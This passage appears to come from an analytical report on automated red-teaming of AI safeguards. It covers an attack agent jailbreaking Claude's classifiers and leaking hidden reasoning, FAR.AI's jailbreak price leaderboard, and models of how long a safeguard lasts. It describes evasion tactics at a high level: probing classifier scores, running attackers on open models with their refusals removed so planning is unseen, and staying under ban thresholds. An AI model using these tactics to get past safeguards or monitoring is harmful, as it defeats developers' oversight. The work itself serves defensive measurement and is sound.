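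The counts are also rough, because a sample may miss an approach that appears in the full records, and another model might have divided the same attacks into more or fewer types. Anvil can start from strategies that researchers supply. If some of those came from earlier bounties, part of the overlap exists because people found the approach first.

A developer that replaced its bounty with an agent like Anvil would save time but could lose a third of the types of attack it now learns about. Running both would cost little by comparison, and the agent might turn a weak approach found by a person into a strong one.

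### Cybersecurity and a dispute over what counts

In the cybersecurity tests, the target had to carry out a complete attack in a simulated environment without setting off a classifier, whereas in the biology tests it only had to provide information. The cybersecurity tasks came from four benchmarks, two of them internal to Anthropic. ExploitBench V8 has 41 tasks based on old flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and ExploitGym uses old flaws in open-source software. Anvil got Opus 5 to complete the great majority of the tasks with the model's safeguards on.

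The contest with outside experts used six tasks from a set called Cybertasks and four model endpoints, again making 24 pairs. The experts attempted 22 and reported success in 11. When Anthropic checked the records, it found that in nine of these the experts had used another model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run some of the attack code. Anthropic counted an attack only if the guarded model did every step, which left the experts with two successes. Anvil succeeded in all 24 pairs and took between half an hour and three and a half hours to find its first success. It also succeeded on the ExploitBench and Firefox tasks on which the experts had failed.

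Anthropic's rule makes sense as a test of its classifiers, because if an unguarded model writes the dangerous part, the result shows little about whether the classifier would have stopped the guarded one. But a criminal who wants working attack code will use whatever combination of models produces it, so the experts' 11 successes may be the better guide to the danger from skilled people. The comparison is also unfair to the experts if they did not know about the rule when they started, because they would have had no reason to avoid the easier route.

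Some of the experts' failures may also be due to stopping too early. Anvil typically needed between 1,000 and 10,000 messages to complete a task with the safeguards on. If the 42,000 requests by the two outside teams came from this contest, the teams averaged about 1,900 for each pair they attempted.

The disagreement over counting mainly affects the size of Anvil's lead, which is large under either rule. Anvil broke all 24 pairs even under Anthropic's stricter rule. The experts broke 2 under that rule and 11, half of the pairs they attempted, under their own looser one.

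### Tools that outsiders lack

Anthropic also compared Anvil with its previous best automated red-teaming system. With a similar attack budget, the older system completed 75 of the 124 Cybertasks (60%) and Anvil completed 118 (95%).

Like Dou and Yang's agent, the older system could already rewind a conversation, but it had no tools for checking the classifier's scores or exploring complex strategies. Anvil has both kinds of tool, so the comparison cannot show how much each added. If Anvil also ran on a newer Claude model, the newer model may account for some of the 43 extra tasks.

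The scores could matter a great deal because they show which of two blocked attempts came closer to passing. AISI's researchers spent months developing a way to get a useful signal from yes-or-no answers, but Anthropic can give Anvil the scores, which are a better signal.

Human attackers also do better with more access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government red-teamers safeguard prototypes before release, and versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. The company says this led to more sophisticated discoveries. A fair comparison would therefore give the experts the scores that Anvil receives, or withhold them from both.

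The extra access is an advantage for a developer, because a classifier that holds up against an attacker that can see its scores should hold up better against one that cannot. But Anvil's speed probably overstates how quickly an outsider could work with the same Claude model through an ordinary account.

### Leaks of hidden reasoning

Anthropic hides the full text of its models' reasoning from users. Developers do this partly because competitors could train their own models on it. Anthropic tested whether an attacker could get guarded models to reveal their reasoning on mathematics, science and programming tasks. It scored each leak for completeness and counted those above a set threshold as substantial.

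Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests. Human experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many, which took more than 27 hours. That is about one request a second, so the experts were almost certainly using programs to automate their search too.

Luck heavily affects how many requests a first success takes. If both sides had the same fixed chance of success on every request, one would still need at least 235 times as many requests as the other a little under 1% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for Anvil's lead, but the size of the lead is very uncertain. Under the simple assumption that each side has its own fixed chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio is about 6 to 9,000.

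The rest of the campaign provides better evidence. By the time Anvil had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first leak, it had succeeded on at least 38 of the 76 target tasks. Over the whole campaign it sent about 132,000 requests in 649 sessions, while the experts sent about 2.04 million. The worst leaks on each side were about equally severe. 智东西 reports that Anthropic sees Anvil's advantage here as efficiency and coverage. The experts could reach the same result, but they needed far more requests and did so on fewer tasks.

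A developer monitoring for attacks can rely on volume to detect them if it expects each to take a hundred thousand requests. But an ordinary account could send Anvil's 435 requests in an afternoon, so the developer would have to recognise an attack like this much sooner.

### How much the classifiers still slowed Anvil

Anvil kept getting past the classifiers, but it needed many more messages to do so. Most cybersecurity tasks took between 100 and 1,000 messages with safeguards off and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them on. The typical increase was therefore around tenfold, and the largest was 28-fold. On ExploitBench, the hardest of the benchmarks, Anvil needed an average of about 2,800 messages per task.

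The extra messages cost an attacker money, and the classifier blocks many of them. Each blocked attempt can count against the attacker's account, a record that an unguarded model would not produce. In more than 84% of its sessions, Anvil made at least five attempts in a row to find what the classifier would let through, and a system that looks at an account's whole history could learn to detect such runs. An attacker also has to repeat much of this process for each new task, unlike with a universal jailbreak.

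Classifiers can require little extra computation, about 1% for the newer design in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Anvil may have faced a different design in the cybersecurity tests, so the comparison is loose, but a defence that adds about 1% to the developer's computation and makes the attacker send ten times as many messages is worthwhile even if it never stops a determined attacker.

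Anvil also helped Anthropic measure updates to the classifiers that prevent reasoning leaks. The researchers built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Evaluations using the library took three hours instead of about a day and still ranked the versions of the safeguard in the same order. The researchers then compared three kinds of evidence: replays of fixed attacks, runs in which Anvil adapted to the safeguard, and the success rate of extraction attempts in real API traffic.

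| Measure | Earlier safeguards | Later safeguards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% | 79 times fewer |
| Requests until half of Anvil's sessions succeeded, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 | 3.4 times more |
| Requests until half of Anvil's sessions succeeded, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 | 3.0 times more |
| Success in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% | 2.3 times lower |
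| Success in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% | no successes left |

On the Opus models, the replay test shows a much larger improvement in the safeguards than the other measures do. The safeguards improved almost eightyfold against fixed attacks, but Anvil, which can adapt its attacks, needed only about three times as many requests. Nasr and colleagues found that fixed attacks also overstated the strength of published defences, and here the same problem appears at a company that tests its safeguards seriously. Real extraction attempts on Opus 5 became a little under half as likely to succeed, which is much closer to Anvil's threefold change than to the replay result.

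Real attackers' measured success rate fell to 0% on Fable 5.1, while Anvil could still succeed. We would expect this difference if real attackers were weaker than Anvil or gave up sooner. The 0% rate is stronger evidence if it is based on more attempts. With no successes in 100 attempts, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Anthropic can also count only the attempts it recognises, and it might miss those of a skilful attacker.

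Anthropic cautions that the fall in real attacks cannot all be attributed to Anvil, because it made other improvements during the same period. The safeguards did better against Anvil and against real attackers at about the same time. To measure Anvil's contribution, Anthropic would have to use an update developed without Anvil on some of its traffic and compare the results, which would mean knowingly giving some users a weaker safeguard.

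Agents may be able to do more of the repair work themselves. Inspired by Anvil, Skye and Eam (2026) gave the job of defence to an agent in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol a version of Google's open model Gemma 4 12B with its refusals removed, and 12 hours to make it safe again by writing training examples, retraining the model and testing it. On questions not used for practice, the share of replies giving harmful help fell from 71% to 0.2%, below the 4% for Google's official release.

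The repaired model also refused 7% of harmless requests, which exceeded the limit Skye and Eam had set in advance. The official release refused 2%. More importantly, they tested the repaired model on fixed questions. Given the gap between fixed and adaptive tests in Anthropic's results, the 0.2% is weak evidence of how the model would do against an attack agent.

### Safeguards on the attacker's own model

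Anvil broke safeguards more often when it ran on a stronger Claude model. This fits Panfilov's finding that more capable models make better attackers, and extends it to production classifiers. Anthropic therefore has to repeat its tests as its models improve.

An outsider could not simply use Claude to build a copy of Anvil, because Anthropic's researchers ran it on an attacker model without the usual safeguards. When they turned the safeguards on, up to 97% of the red-teaming sessions were blocked, and 85% of the blocked sessions ended at the first request. The same classifiers that Anvil attacks can therefore keep other people from using Claude as the attacker.

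At a 97% block rate, about one session in 33 still gets through, and Anvil's leak campaign used hundreds of sessions. This arithmetic leaves out account bans, which would make such a campaign harder. But the block rate could also be lower against someone trying to disguise the work, because they would be attacking two sets of safeguards and could adapt to both.

An attacker could avoid the problem by using an open model with its refusals removed, as Panfilov and colleagues did. No developer can then block the sessions or see the planning, though the target's developer still sees every attempt that reaches the target. The attacker gives up some ability, but it may not be much, since Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, wrote attack algorithms about as good as those of Claude Opus 4.6.

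Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) says that it will maintain the rigour of its protections but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". The company also aims to have a system by January 2027 that investigates suspicious patterns across many users with little or no human help, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. Such a system could catch an attacker whose model Anthropic does not control. To learn how much it needs one, Anthropic could run Anvil on the best open model without the classifier scores and count the requests needed to break the same safeguards from an ordinary account.

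## The price of breaking deployed models

Anthropic tested Anvil on its own models, so the results cannot show how its safeguards compare with those of other companies. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tried the same jailbreaks on models from four companies and estimated what it would cost an attacker to find one that works reliably. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts that cost at under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held".

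### The same attacks on every model

The full report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, describes 67 jailbreak components, taken mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Software combined these at random into 1,000 complete jailbreaks, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations by hand. The researchers tried these jailbreaks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Language models generated the requests, and the researchers selected and checked them.

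A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. To save money, the researchers first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it succeeded on fewer than four. They tested the remaining jailbreaks on 24 new requests and then on the full 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by the expert |
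|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's choices were universal about 12 times as often as random choices on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. Experience therefore saves an attacker many failed attempts on a weak model, but it made no difference on the two strongest models.

The random search ran with almost no human involvement, and three automated judges scored the replies. People had written the components and built the software beforehand, and no attack agent took part. The researchers left out all methods that adjust an attack after seeing the target's replies, because they cost too much to run at this scale. The leaderboard therefore shows the cost of automated attacks that don't learn from failed attempts, which makes it a useful baseline for agents.

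### What the price includes

FAR.AI calculated two prices. The simpler one is the total spent on a model's random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This gives the headline figures of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and implies that the searches cost about $3,700 and $5,000 respectively.

The second price is an estimate for an attacker who stops at the first success:

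price = cost per query × queries per candidate × candidates until success × adjustment for near-duplicates.

This attacker tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests and continues only if at least half succeed. Candidates that pass get 103 queries in all, enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. Suppose a query costs $0.10, a tenth of the candidates pass the first screen and one in fifty is universal. The attacker then sends an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries per candidate and tries an average of 50 candidates to find a universal one, for a total of $87.50. This price is multiplied by an adjustment that is larger when the successful jailbreaks resemble one another, because ten variations on one idea expose only one weakness. An adjustment of 1.5 would bring the total to $131. With the same adjustment but no first screen,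 the total would be $773.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | None found | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

By this estimate, Gemini costs more than $300 to break in every domain, so "under $300" is true only of the simpler average. The two methods also give different results for Grok's weakest domain. The launch post lists cyber at $24, but in the table cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok was broken. The post also describes the $58 attack as working in every domain, but a jailbreak had to work in only one domain to count, and no jailbreak was universal in biology.

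The ranking of the models is more reliable than the prices. It stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried, while the median price of breaking Gemini ranged from $285 to $3,300 depending on how many queries the attacker used for screening.

Both prices cover only the developer's charges for queries, not labour or lost accounts, and they apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Replacing lost accounts could cost more than the queries. The first stage of the random search sent 40,000 queries to each model, or about 635 for every universal jailbreak on Grok and 2,200 for every one on Gemini. An attacker who lost a $20 account every hundred queries would pay another $127 per universal jailbreak on Grok and $444 on Gemini.

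### What it means that a model held

By FAR.AI's statistical estimate, finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists, would cost more than $14,200 on average. When none of 1,000 random candidates succeeds, the true success rate is probably below 0.3%, so an attacker would need to try at least 330 candidates on average. At a rate of 0.3%, though, about a quarter of attackers would succeed within their first hundred candidates.

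The $14,200 also looks too high. FAR.AI gives the same figure for an attacker who screens candidates with eight queries and for one who gives every candidate the full 103. Its own formula implies that screening would cut the cost to about a thirteenth on a model where almost nothing passes the screen. If $14,200 is right for the full test, an attacker who screens would spend about $1,100. The gap between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models would then be at least 19-fold, compared with 245-fold on the published figures.

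An error in the other direction makes the weak models look safer than they are. People checked the automated judges and found that they missed 23.6% of successful replies and wrongly passed 2.3% of failures. At those rates, a jailbreak would have to work about 98% of the time to score 75%. In biology the judges missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would typically score about 67% and fail the test.

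This may be one reason why all four models resisted the biology jailbreaks. It cannot be the only one, because ten of the expert's jailbreaks passed the biology test on Grok 4.3, the previous version. Filters are probably a bigger reason. When the researchers sent the harmful requests to Gemini without a jailbreak, Google's service blocked at least 97% of the biology requests before the model could answer, but none of the cyber requests. Grok's service blocked more than 80% of the biology requests and none of the cyber requests.

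A model could count as unbroken even if it answered some harmful requests, as long as no fixed jailbreak passed a strict test in any domain. The result is weak evidence that a model would resist attackers who adapt. Anvil, for example, found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's biology classifiers.

FAR.AI also turned its test into a minimal standard, which requires developers to defend against any known or easily found combination of the 67 components. Each required defence is already in use at some company. These defences include filters on inputs and outputs and monitoring of the model's reasoning. Failing the standard is good evidence that safeguards are weak, but passing is much weaker evidence that they are strong, because a developer can train a model against a fixed list of components. It is harder to prepare in this way for the minimum test that Panfilov and colleagues proposed,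 in which a coding agent designs the attack. FAR.AI plans to add adaptive attacks in later versions.

### After July

FAR.AI intended to update the leaderboard with each major release. In November 2026 it tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, in a separate study. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and with up to 99.4% when they used one short, reusable attack. An attacker who can get the same help from Kimi has no reason to pay to break Claude Fable 5. Making the best-defended models expensive to break therefore protects the public only to the extent that those models can do things other models can't.

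The July price for Grok is probably out of date. F5 Labs, a security company's research group, gave Grok 4.5 a security score of 45.2, the lowest on its list and well below the 70.3 for Grok 4.3. The newer Grok 4.7 scored 93.3 and ranked third in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. F5 Labs uses different attacks from FAR.AI's, so we can't calculate a new price from its scores, but a change this large suggests that xAI improved its safeguards within months.

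### Expert hours and single attempts

AISI measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which Davies describes as a method for consistently getting accurate harmful information over many exchanges with the model. This definition is stricter than FAR.AI's in one respect, because FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were accurate.

Davies reported that the time experts needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. At $100 an hour, that would have raised the labour cost from about $17 to $700. These figures exclude the cost of queries and the years the experts spent developing their skills, so a beginner would need longer. AISI also found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

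Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, collects attacks through public competitions and uses them to test new models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single attempt breaks a model. The latest scores are from November 2026.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

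All three models did slightly worse on biology than on chemistry, whereas biology was the only domain in which all four of FAR.AI's models withstood the attacks. These results don't directly contradict each other because the models are different, but the two measures can give conflicting results even for the same model.

Suppose two models each face 100 jailbreaks on 100 harmful requests. On the first model, every jailbreak works on three requests. On the second, 99 jailbreaks never work and one works on every request. A random attempt succeeds 3% of the time against the first model and 1% against the second, so the second looks safer on Gray Swan's measure. The first looks safer on FAR.AI's measure, because only the second has a universal jailbreak. AISI's experts might break either model faster, depending on how easily they could guess the one good jailbreak or improve the weak ones.

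A model's rank also depends on whether the ranking penalizes refusals of harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A model that refused everything would get a perfect result in FAR.AI's or Gray Swan's tests but a poor one on this index. The difference matters for Claude Fable 5, whose service blocked all of FAR.AI's plain harmful requests before the model could answer. Anthropic acknowledges that it made Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers more cautious than those on earlier models, and that they therefore block some harmless requests.

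### A price is an upper bound

The published price of an attack is an upper limit on the price of the cheapest one. If a team finds an attack that costs $58, a cheaper one may exist that nobody has tried. This limit applies only to attackers with the same software and access. An attacker who has to build the software first may pay far more.

The $14,200 for the strongest models is a lower bound only for random combinations of FAR.AI's 67 components. A different kind of attack could be much cheaper to run. AISI's boundary-point algorithm got past the classifiers on an earlier Claude model for $330 in queries.

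The published price may also not reflect cheaper attacks that researchers have kept to themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks they find. (Gleave runs FAR.AI.) If researchers don't disclose them, developers and the public will think a model is harder to break than it is.

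### What the attacker gets for the money

A cheap jailbreak may give an attacker little useful help. FAR.AI's judges checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they would help anyone do something they could not already do. Two proposals from 2026 would rate jailbreaks partly on whether they provide that kind of help.

Anthropic's draft cybersecurity scale runs from 0, for a merely informative finding, to 4, for a critical one. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers give each jailbreak four scores. Capability gain is how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, and breadth is how many kinds of target or task it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain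 the jailbreak.

A jailbreak with no capability gain gets a 0 overall, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the four scores together set a minimum level. Reviewers can raise that level, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but cannot lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find the flaw when no other tool could, it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. Severity, like uplift, depends on the baseline, so a jailbreak can become less serious without any change to the model.

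In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposed its own scale for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the scale to CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws, and reports that the new scale grades capability gained, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four scores.

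On Anthropic's scale, FAR.AI's cyber jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 would probably score high on breadth, since they work on most of the requests, and on discoverability, since they use mostly public components. Their capability gain is unknown. If the answers contained only textbook material, an attacker would get nothing of value for the $58. A jailbreak that costs more but works on a stronger model could be far more dangerous.

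An attack agent does not change what the target model knows, so it should have little effect on the score for capability gain, except by getting fuller answers. It could change the other scores a lot. Anthropic gives a jailbreak that takes months of specialist work the lowest score for discoverability. That score would be wrong if an agent available to criminals could find the same jailbreak in two days.

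### Labour or queries

An agent can save an attacker very little money on a weakly defended model. Once someone has the software, the random search costs $58 on Grok 4.5 and needs no expert. An agent that chose components as well as FAR.AI's expert did would need about a twelfth as many candidates, but it could save at most $58, which is less than an hour of the expert's time would cost.

Labour is a much larger part of the price on well-defended models. Seven hours of an AISI expert's time costs about $700, and the months of work behind the boundary-point algorithm cost far more than its queries. Agents can replace much of this work, as Anvil did within two days against the biology classifiers. Many attackers lack the skill as well as the time. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts in its competitions, and only 1,179 people succeeded. Some of the others may have given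 up early, but an agent would probably help these people more than an expert.

The agent's computing replaces some of the labour cost and appears to be cheap. A benchmark called *Adversarial Cost to Exploit* measured how much an autonomous attacker spent on tokens to breach six small models working as agents. According to the news site AInauten, the average was $10.21 for Claude Haiku 4.5, $1.15 for GPT-5.4 Nano and under $1 for each of the other four. Even the highest figure would pay for only six minutes of an expert's time at $100 an hour. However, breaching a small model is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak for a leading one, so these prices cannot be used to estimate Anvil's.

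Agents also need fewer queries on some tasks. Anvil needed far fewer than the human experts to extract hidden reasoning, but most of its cybersecurity attacks still took thousands of messages. Using fewer queries saves an attacker little money directly, but it means fewer lost accounts and less activity for monitoring to detect. A developer facing agents can therefore raise the price of an attack more by catching and banning accounts quickly than by relying on the cost of queries or the scarcity of experts.

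## Forecasting how long a safeguard will hold

FAR.AI's prices, AISI's expert hours and Anvil's request counts each describe one version of a model on one date. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how those figures will change while the model is in use.

The release of Claude Fable 5 shows how hard it is to predict from pre-release tests how long a safeguard will hold. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, several organisations, including AISI, had red-teamed its safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. By 12 June, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round them. It imposed export controls that day, and Anthropic suspended access for everybody because it could not check users' nationality.

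Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treats the jailbreak as a failure of the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow bypass that got the model to identify some software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak on 30 June, the day before it restored access. The safeguards therefore lasted at most three days if a narrow bypass counts as failure, and at least three weeks if only a universal jailbreak does, although the public could attack the model for only the first three days.

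Even with an agreed standard, a success rate measured at release is a poor predictor of how long a safeguard will hold. Attackers get better models and tools and learn from one another, while the tested version stays the same.

### Success as a function of budget and date

A more useful forecast would give the chance of success for each attack budget on each date. Let *B* be the number of requests an attacker can afford, and let *M*(*t*) be the number at which half of attackers succeed on date *t*. If every request has the same chance of success, then

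chance of success = 1 − 2^(−*B* / *M*(*t*)).

This is the repeated-attempt formula written in terms of the halfway point. A better safeguard raises *M*, and a better attacker lowers it.

Suppose half of attackers succeed within 3,000 requests. The developer releases an update that triples this number to 9,000, but a new generation of attack agents then needs only a third as many requests, which brings the number back to 3,000.

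| Situation | Requests for 50% success | Success with 300 requests | Success with 3,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old safeguard, old attacker | 3,000 | 7% | 50% |
| Updated safeguard, old attacker | 9,000 | 2% | 21% |
| Updated safeguard, new attacker | 3,000 | 7% | 50% |
| Old safeguard, new attacker | 1,000 | 19% | 88% |

The new attacker exactly offsets the effect of the update. The update was still worth making, because without it the new attacker would succeed 88% of the time with 3,000 requests. The update also still works against anyone who has only the old attacker, so its value depends on how quickly the new one spreads.

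If attackers improve at a steady rate, we can also work out how long an update lasts. Let *h* be the number of months in which the requests needed fall by half. An update that multiplies the requests needed by *g* then lasts

*h* × log₂(*g*) months

before attackers are back where they started. A threefold improvement lasts about 5 months if the requests needed halve every three months, and 19 months if they halve every year. An improvement as large as the 40-fold rise in expert time that AISI reported for biological misuse would last about 16 months at the faster rate and more than five years at the slower one.

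Real progress is less smooth than this. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, other attackers can get past the safeguard with only a few requests until the developer fixes the weakness. A forecast therefore has to cover both attackers who search for their own jailbreaks and those who copy published ones.

### How fast attackers improve

The growth rate is the forecast input with the least evidence. Panfilov's curve relates attack success to the attacker's exam score, but it doesn't show how success changes over time, and the slope may differ for an agent attacking a classifier.

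Anvil's results give a rough idea of how large one step can be. On a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks (95%) and Anthropic's previous system completed 75 (60%). In the formula above, those success rates correspond to 4.4 and 1.3 times the halfway budget, so Anvil was about 3.3 times as efficient as its predecessor. The true factor is probably higher, because tasks differ in difficulty and the hardest are usually completed last.

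That is close to the threefold gains in Anthropic's updates against reasoning leaks, as measured with Anvil. The similarity suggests that the imaginary case in the table is realistic in size, but it doesn't show that the two gains have cancelled each other out, because the tasks were different. Nobody can calculate a monthly rate from a single step without the dates of the two systems and a longer series.

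Comparing new models with one another does not measure the rate either. AISI's 40-fold rise shows that one developer's newer model was much harder to break than an older model had been, but not how much effort breaking the older model would take today. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's team had recently got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The experts may have improved as well as the safeguards, so six hours of their work in 2026 may amount to a stronger attack than six hours did in 2025.

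Developers could measure directly how fast *M* falls by keeping an old model with its safeguards and running each new generation of attack agent against it with the same budget and judge. They could also test the forecasting method on past data by fitting a curve to results from attackers before some date and checking its forecast against results from later ones. A curve that fails this check would be a poor basis for a release decision.

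### Patching, detection and bans

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives unusually specific figures for how long patching takes. Building a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours, though deploying it can take days. Anthropic expected to fix many weaknesses within one to ten days, but a fundamental weakness exposed by a sophisticated attack could take weeks or months to fix.

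To test such a patch, Anthropic divided about 16,000 red-team prompts by date. It had a language model write variations on the earlier attacks and trained the classifier on them. Success on the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the people who wrote the later attacks had not faced the patched classifier, so this was the kind of fixed test that overstates a defence. The patch also raised the share of one set of advanced biology questions that was blocked from 17.9% to 21.5%. Fable 5's new classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic says it also flags harmless coding requests more often.

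Patching speed matters most for public jailbreaks. If a fix takes *d* days and the next public jailbreak appears *w* days after the fix, the model is exposed for

*d* / (*d* + *w*)

of the time. With a fix every time in three days and a wait of 27 days, that is 10%. If agents help people find jailbreaks three times as fast, the wait shrinks to nine days and the exposure rises to 25%. The developer would have to produce each fix in one day to get back to 10%.

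Detection instead makes each request more expensive for the attacker. If an attacker loses a $20 account every hundred requests, the 9,000 requests in the table use up 90 accounts, which cost $1,800. The new attacker's 3,000 requests use up 30 accounts, which cost $600. But if the developer bans accounts after 20 requests, those 3,000 requests use up 150 accounts and cost $3,000, even if the attacker keeps everything it learned from the lost accounts. Earlier bans can therefore offset a large improvement in attackers without any change to the classifier.

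### Who can get an unrestricted attacker

Anthropic's safeguards can block most attempts to run an agent like Anvil on Claude, so an outsider would probably use an open-weight model instead. How far these models lag behind the best closed ones affects how long a developer has before outsiders can use an attacker as capable as its own.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first reached the same score on an index of benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily and drops when a strong new open model appears, so a figure from a release day understates the lag attackers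 usually face.

Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open models lagged by an average of four months in general ability between January and May 2026. Its October estimate for cybersecurity, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, was six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The difference may arise because developers tune open models to tests they can see, which would make the public figures understate the lag.

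Open models may not lag further in cybersecurity than in general. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found a shorter lag in cybersecurity for that open model. GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched a closed model from the previous December overall and one from February in cybersecurity. None of these studies measured skill at breaking safeguards. Kimi K2.6 wrote gradient attacks about as good as Claude Opus 4.6's, so the lag may be shorter for some kinds of attack.

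Models' unwillingness to attack safeguards is a smaller obstacle than their lack of ability. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test in which Scale AI sent 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts to six models. The leading open-weight model gave harmful, usable answers to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. Each prompt was a single message with no follow-up. The prompts asked for help with cyberattacks in general, so a model that refused them might still agree to attack another model's safeguards, or the reverse.

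Safeguards on an open model also tend to be easy to remove or bypass. Baptista and Chen reported that the Chinese company Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests, but critics said such measures are harder to enforce once people can download and alter a model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but their result is consistent with the near-total success of one short attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

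Together, these estimates suggest that a model released today will face willing attackers of about its own general ability within three to seven months, or perhaps ten. The developer may have longer to prepare, because it has its model before the public does. Outsiders may also take longer to get something like Anvil or GPT-Red, since an open model does not come with Anvil's tools or GPT-Red's training.

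When an attacker gets a capable agent also depends on money, because the largest open models need several expensive processors. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. If that still holds, people with little money will get an attacking agent of a given capability some months after well-funded groups do.

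### How safety cases use such estimates

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one kind that relies on the model being unable to give dangerous help and another that relies on safeguards. The second kind depends on a forecast, stated or not, of how the safeguards will perform.

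Anthropic's 2025 report covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its argument is mostly qualitative, and it gives no numerical estimate of the risk of catastrophe because there are too few real-world data. It assumes that someone with basic scientific training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make such a weapon. The most likely way to get those answers would be a universal jailbreak that anyone could find online, so Anthropic tries to show that such jailbreaks will be rare and short-lived.

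The main evidence is the 2025 public challenge. Its four winners each needed at least 33 hours to answer all eight questions, and averaged about 50. Anthropic then offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or up to $520 an hour for 50 hours of work. It expected good public jailbreaks to be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less". In the exposure formula, this means the wait is at least four to nine times as long as each fix.

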